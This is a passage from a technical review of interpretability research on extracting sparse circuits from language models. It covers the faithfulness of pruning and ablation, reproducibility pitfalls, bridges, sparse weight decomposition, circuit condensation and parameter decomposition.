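A loss of 0.69 is what guessing by coin toss would give, so the adversary reduces the circuit to chance performance. The adversary can also undo the effect of normalisation. In the earlier example, it could restore the unrelated activity of size 30, which would reduce the one-node signal from 0.71 to 0.03. The comment on Drori's post therefore argues that adversarial ablation makes frozen scales unnecessary.

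An adversary with too much freedom can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in the other nodes. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't fit the noise in each prompt. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses random partial ablations on pieces of weight matrices instead of nodes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the random choices with adversarial ones and called a set of pieces mechanistically faithful only if the important pieces are sufficient together with any combination of the others.

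Drori also tried a simpler check. For each node in the full model, it measures how much the task loss rises when that node alone is ablated, then counts how many of the 20 or so most important nodes are in the circuit. All the circuits Drori looked at scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly everything, and Drori suspects they mainly keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. A low score may therefore overstate how much of the computation the circuit misses.

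### The evidence for Gao and colleagues' circuits

Gao and colleagues showed that the pruned circuit has low task loss and that the sparse model does much worse at the task without it. The second result rules out a circuit made of irrelevant nodes. It is weaker evidence about what the nodes do, because a node can be essential to the model and still play a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

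Their bracket-counting circuit passed a harder test by predicting errors that the full model then made on long lists. The nonsense circuits could not pass this test, because they already mispredict the full model's behavior on ordinary sentences. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gives evidence for sparse training that does not depend on pruned circuits, because its tests leave the rest of the model intact.

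Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation "is not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two parts. If a researcher claims that two activations of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. If the researcher claims that a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance either. Their circuits did not meet this standard. They passed the first part on only some tasks, and early experiments suggested that the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

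They still expect mean ablation to underestimate circuits more often than it overestimates them, because unusual activations should harm a model's performance much more often than they help it. This is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but a search over thousands of nodes selects for the rare combinations that help, and Drori's nonsense task suggests that it can find them.

Drori's evidence does not apply directly to mean ablation, though. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, although a commenter on the post had generally found the opposite in other experiments. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. The models in the replication were also smaller than most of Gao and colleagues' models and were trained on stories instead of code.

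Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation to activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, the paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Patching leaves the name unchanged, so the search can drop the nodes that copy the name even though the model needs them. Mean ablation removes the name, which reveals that those nodes are missing. Edge Pruning also takes its replacement activations from related prompts, so it may miss the parts of a circuit that handle what the prompts share.

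Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. The next step would be to choose a better test of faithfulness, change the search so that it finds circuits that pass, and see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Until someone does this, the sixteenfold difference Gao and colleagues reported is between the smallest circuits that can do a task. The difference between the circuits the models actually use could be larger or smaller.

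### How the result depends on extraction and comparison

Even a reliable search may not identify a unique circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examines language models in which two circuits that share few edges both keep nearly the full model's accuracy on a task. If researchers report only the first circuit they find, readers cannot know whether another would support a different explanation.

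The July 2026 study by Sheng and Fu shows how much a claim can depend on a detail that papers often leave out. They asked whether a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero use the same attention heads to choose steps in a proof. For each model they took the ten heads with the highest scores and calculated

$$\frac{\text{heads in both lists}}{\text{heads in either list}} .$$

The average was 0.666, about what two models would get if they shared eight of their top ten heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so both models tended to get the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the average fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

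A separate analysis without ties supports the lower figure. It scored individual weights, added up the scores for each head, and found an overlap of 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 for heads picked at random.

Comparisons within a single model can also mislead. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, and the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size from the 75% sparse model overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77. The ranking of the groups agreed more than chance would predict, so the method did recover something consistent, though much less than the raw overlap suggests.

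Claims about circuit size were more stable than claims about which components a circuit contains. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different earlier stages of training. The order of these models by circuit size stayed the same across repeated extractions and two ways of representing attention heads. A researcher could therefore be right that one model has smaller circuits than another even if repeated extractions don't find the same components. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the extraction rule, the loss threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

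A circuit that matches the model well in patching tests can still be a poor guide to which parts can be deleted. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares ways of choosing which parts of a 3-billion-parameter language model to delete. The best circuit-based method kept 98.6% of the original accuracy on yes-or-no questions after removing 30% of the model. Two others kept only 57.1% and 50.2%, although their circuits had matched the model well in patching tests. Across ten methods, those with a better match tended to have lower accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). This may be because patching leaves realistic activations outside the circuit, whereas deletion removes them. The comparison covers only one model, one task and one random seed.

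### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The pronoun shortcut is an example of a more general problem, where a simplified model matches the original on familiar data but behaves differently elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem without pruning any weights. They trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models learned to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

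The researchers then simplified how the second layer computes its attention. One method kept only the few directions in which the layer's queries and keys varied most across a sample of training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail there.

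Another simplification would have led an auditor to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the original model. It gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring token and matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original got about 75% of these deeper cases right, and the simplified model did slightly better.

Friedman and his co-authors found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction. They may be largest where the model has to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues point to the same answer.

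*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a reason why simplification can remove some abilities before others. In one experiment, a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance. It needed at least four directions to do better. The hard feature accounted for little of the variation, so this method discarded it first.

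## Sparse descriptions of existing dense language models

A sparse model takes far more compute to train than a dense one of similar ability, and its circuits may differ from those in the dense models people use. Researchers have therefore tried to extract small circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues train a second, sparse model and link it to the dense one. Sparse weight decomposition keeps the dense model but rewrites its weight matrices in another form. Circuit condensation trains the dense model further until a behaviour needs fewer connections.

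### Bridges to a second model

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense model that has already been trained. Each transformer layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (a block of ordinary neurons). Before every sublayer, a bridge converts between the two models' activations. Its encoder $f_i$ multiplies the dense model's activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results. Its decoder $g_i$ is a single matrix that converts the sparse model's activations back into the dense model's.

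Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the dense and sparse activations before sublayer $i$. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training reduces the translation error

$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big),$$

where NMSE is a normalised mean squared error. Two further terms come from hybrid runs. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to sublayer $i$, the encoder translates, and the sparse model finishes. The other kind starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. If $y^d$ is the dense model's output and $y_i^{d\to s}$ and $y_i^{s\to d}$ are the hybrids' outputs, these terms are

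$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, y_i^{d\to s}\big) + \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, y_i^{s\to d}\big).$$

The hybrid runs reveal errors that barely affect the first term. Suppose 100 channels vary equally and one of them carries the type of quotation mark. A bridge that loses this channel has a squared error of only 1%, but a hybrid run can no longer close strings correctly. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, which can be divided between the two models in $2^8 = 256$ ways, but Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch between the models once.

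They then tested whether a change to one channel of the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. If the channel's activation at token $t$ is $a_t$, and would be $a'_t$ in a contrasting prompt, they add

$$\Delta h_t = \alpha\,(a'_t - a_t)\, b$$

to the dense model's activations. Here $b$ is the bridge's row for that channel, rescaled to allow for the different sizes of activations in the two models, and $\alpha$ sets the strength between 0 and 1.

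The first test used a channel that separates single from double quotation marks. When Gao and colleagues moved the channel towards its single-quote value on a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply.

The second test concerned how lines end in Python, where a colon follows `while True` and a new line follows `return True`. Another sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, has a channel that is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. When the input was `return True`, the researchers moved this channel towards its `while True` value. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the quote test. The researchers interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

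The quote test is good evidence that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that influences its choice. It is weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit, because it does not check how the dense model computes the quote type. Gao and colleagues also report that dense and sparse models have difficulty with largely the same tokens, but two models can fail on the same token for different reasons. Both steering tests used four-layer models and channels that the researchers picked by hand.

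Bridges still require training a sparse model. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Rewriting a matrix as two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices. For example, suppose a layer multiplies a row of four inputs by

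$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

$W$ has 16 nonzero weights, and every output depends on every input. $A$ and $B$ together have 12 and introduce two intermediate units. The first computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, the second computes $x_3 - x_4$, and each output is a weighted sum of the two. A reader can describe both units in a few words, which is hard to do for the columns of $W$.

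Real matrices do not factor so neatly. If the last entry of $W$ were −1.2 instead of −1, the same $A$ and $B$ would leave a relative error of

$$\frac{\lVert W - AB \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} = \frac{0.2}{9.46} \approx 0.02,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To choose the factors, the program samples the layer's inputs $h$ and minimises the average of $\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$ for a fixed number of nonzero entries. Optimal Brain Compression has the same target, but with a single sparse matrix. The program fits one factor by regularised least squares, keeps its largest entries, does the same for the other factor, and repeats.

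Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters. They compared the resulting circuits with those from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a model using only a few active features at a time. A less accurate replacement can have a smaller circuit, so they measured how much each one raised the loss on new text. For the main comparison, they used only replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001.

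The sparse factors had half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix and raised the loss by 0.0009. Fitting them required 16,384 tokens of text, while the transcoders had trained on about two million. At this matched fidelity, the sparse factors gave circuits with fewer edges on all four tasks.

Another comparison used the task of completing a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a later year. The sparse factors needed 12,303 edges to keep the full task score, while a transcoder needed 184,320. This 15-fold difference is less reliable than the matched results because the factors had only a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix and raised the loss by 0.008, well above the limit for matching.

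The comparison also depends on whether one counts edges or units. Each transcoder feature connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of the matrix, or 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit has 48 features. The sparse units have 768 edges on average, so 12,303 edges correspond to about 16 typical units. The sparse circuit therefore has about a third as many units, each with about a fifth as many edges. A unit with 768 connections is still far harder to read than a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models, which has a few dozen.

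At this sparsity, the relative error in the weights was 0.415, about 20 times that in the small example. When Yan and colleagues fitted the factors to the weights alone, the error fell to 0.366, but the model predicted text less well. As with layer-wise pruning, factors fitted to sample text may not behave like the original matrix on unusual inputs. The small rise in loss is weak evidence that they do, since the other 47 attention and MLP matrices were unchanged.

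Replacing all 48 matrices raised the loss to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached about the same loss, 3.45, but it had trained on 140 times as much text, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The further training aimed at predicting text, with no term for agreement with the original GPT-2, so the result is a new sparse model that started from GPT-2 and only partly describes it.

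Yan and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.5 label six of the units most important for the year task. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The labels are tentative because they came from only 2,048 tokens of text, and many of the published examples are about lobsters. The researchers acknowledge that the units can also change with the sample text, the starting point or the number of nonzero entries.

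### Training a model to use fewer connections

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, changes the dense model so that one behaviour runs through fewer connections. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, which gives GPT-2 2,041 edges and Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, 43,993. As in Edge Pruning, a cut edge carries the activation from an altered prompt. The program starts with every edge and repeats these steps:

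1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original ones, until the pruned model's output probabilities are close to the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy is within five percentage points of the starting level and the adapted model's perplexity on other text is at most 5% higher. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

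Ten successful cuts, each removing 30% of the remaining edges, would take GPT-2 from 2,041 edges to 58, its median circuit size for the first of the four tasks. That task is to identify who receives something. For example, "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The other tasks are to match a verb to its subject, continue a repeated pattern and list a Python function's arguments in order. The table shows the number of edges for four of the eight models.

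| Model | Who receives | Verb agreement | Repeated pattern | Function arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

Across eight models and four tasks, the condensed circuits were smaller than those the best search found in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. The reduction was about 18-fold for recipients and repeated patterns, but only 2.7-fold for function arguments. Repeating the procedure with frozen weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction comes from training the weights.

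Some circuits are small enough to test every subset of their edges. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, each of which has at most 8,192 subsets. Eleven of these circuits contained no smaller subset that still worked. In the unchanged models, the smallest circuit of matching accuracy had 68 edges, far too many for such a test.

As in Edge Pruning, the edge count leaves out the weights inside the components, so a circuit with four edges can still contain millions of weights. It also leaves out the adapter. Training may have moved some of the computation from the connections into the components, which the edge count does not include.

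The method also has to run separately for each behaviour. After condensation, the circuit for the chosen task became easier to find, but the circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size. Senthil Kumar contrasts this with work by Draye and colleagues, who trained existing models to use sparse attention without choosing a behaviour in advance and reported circuits up to 97 times smaller.

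### The original model or a different one

Across all runs, condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model in a median 96.5% of test cases. The probabilities matched less closely, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. With two possible answers, this is about the difference between assigning an answer 90% probability and assigning it 61%.

Evidence also suggests that the condensed circuits use parts that already mattered in the original models. In the unchanged models, the best frozen search typically ranked all the edges of the condensed circuit among its top 13%. The condensed circuits also predicted the original model's mistakes better than frozen circuits cut to the same size, but this comparison is biased towards condensation because a frozen circuit with so few edges may hardly work at all.

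Such a large reduction is a reason for caution. If the original model could do the task through 58 edges alone, it would not have needed an adapter, though the frozen search might have missed those edges. Training probably moved computation that had been shared with other edges onto the remaining ones.

A test on GPT-2 supports this. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 identifies recipients and assigned roles to 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. Senthil Kumar changed the signal from the heads that are supposed to suppress the repeated name, and checked whether the answer changed as the published explanation predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model, which the explanation was written to describe.

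The original GPT-2 also has eight backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Condensation dropped three of them, so someone who studied only the condensed circuit could underestimate how hard it is to switch off the behaviour in the original.

The adapted models were somewhat worse outside the chosen task. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by as much as about 70%. A condensed circuit is best treated as an explanation of the adapted model. It can also suggest hypotheses about the original model, which researchers can test on the original weights.

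### Few active components instead of few weights

Parameter decomposition also leaves the original model unchanged, but seeks a different kind of sparsity. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original, so that only a few components matter for any one input. A component may have no zero weights at all. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

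The input $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, which comes entirely from the first component because the second maps this input to zero. The input $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$, which comes entirely from the second. The description has eight nonzero weights instead of four, but each of these inputs needs only one component.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls it impractical because it requires too much computation and is sensitive to settings, and offers a more scalable method. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this method and decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

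Their program estimates an importance between 0 and 1 for each component at each token. The less important a component is, the further the program may ablate it. Two of the five terms in the training loss penalize changes in the output under these ablations, one for random ablations and the other for ablations chosen by an adversary. Two more lower the importances and penalize components that matter on many tokens. The last term minimizes the part of the original weights that the components don't capture.

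The components can cross the boundaries between attention heads, which node-based circuits cannot do. Bushnaq and colleagues also used them to edit how the model predicts emoticons. In the hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training just the one component whose description mentioned only German worked better than the previous attempt.

The method has trouble with computations that the model uses on every token, as noted in a discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues. In the example above, if every input contained a mixture of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both components would always be active. Counting active components would then give no reason to prefer this split over other ways of dividing the matrix into two parts.

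### Models with a billion parameters or more

Only condensation has a result for complete circuits in models of this size, and those circuits belong to adapted models.

| Method | What changes | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | A second model, trained beside the first | Four layers |
| Sparse weight decomposition | The description of the weights | One matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model; all attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small |
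| Circuit condensation | The model itself | Four billion parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | The description of the weights | A whole model with 67 million parameters; one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, with a modified method |

Yan and colleagues rewrote one matrix in each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and one in Qwen3.5-27B. In the largest model, they fitted the factors with only 2,048 tokens of text, and the loss changed by only 0.0004. The circuits again had fewer edges than those from transcoders. But one matrix is a tiny part of a 27-billion-parameter model, and replacing all of its matrices would be a much harder test. GPT-2's loss rose considerably when they replaced every matrix at once.

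They also tried parameter decomposition on single matrices. In GPT-2 and the Qwen2.5 models, the original training objective did not reach the fidelity they required, so they used a modified version that imitates the matrix's output. In Qwen3.5-27B, the modified version was trained on 200 million tokens and raised the loss by 0.0018, slightly too much for a matched comparison. These results come from researchers who developed a competing method. The original objective also concerns the output of the whole model, so a test on one matrix may understate how well it works.

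Bushnaq and colleagues are more optimistic. In their announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The model they decomposed has about 1/400 as many parameters as Qwen3.5-27B.
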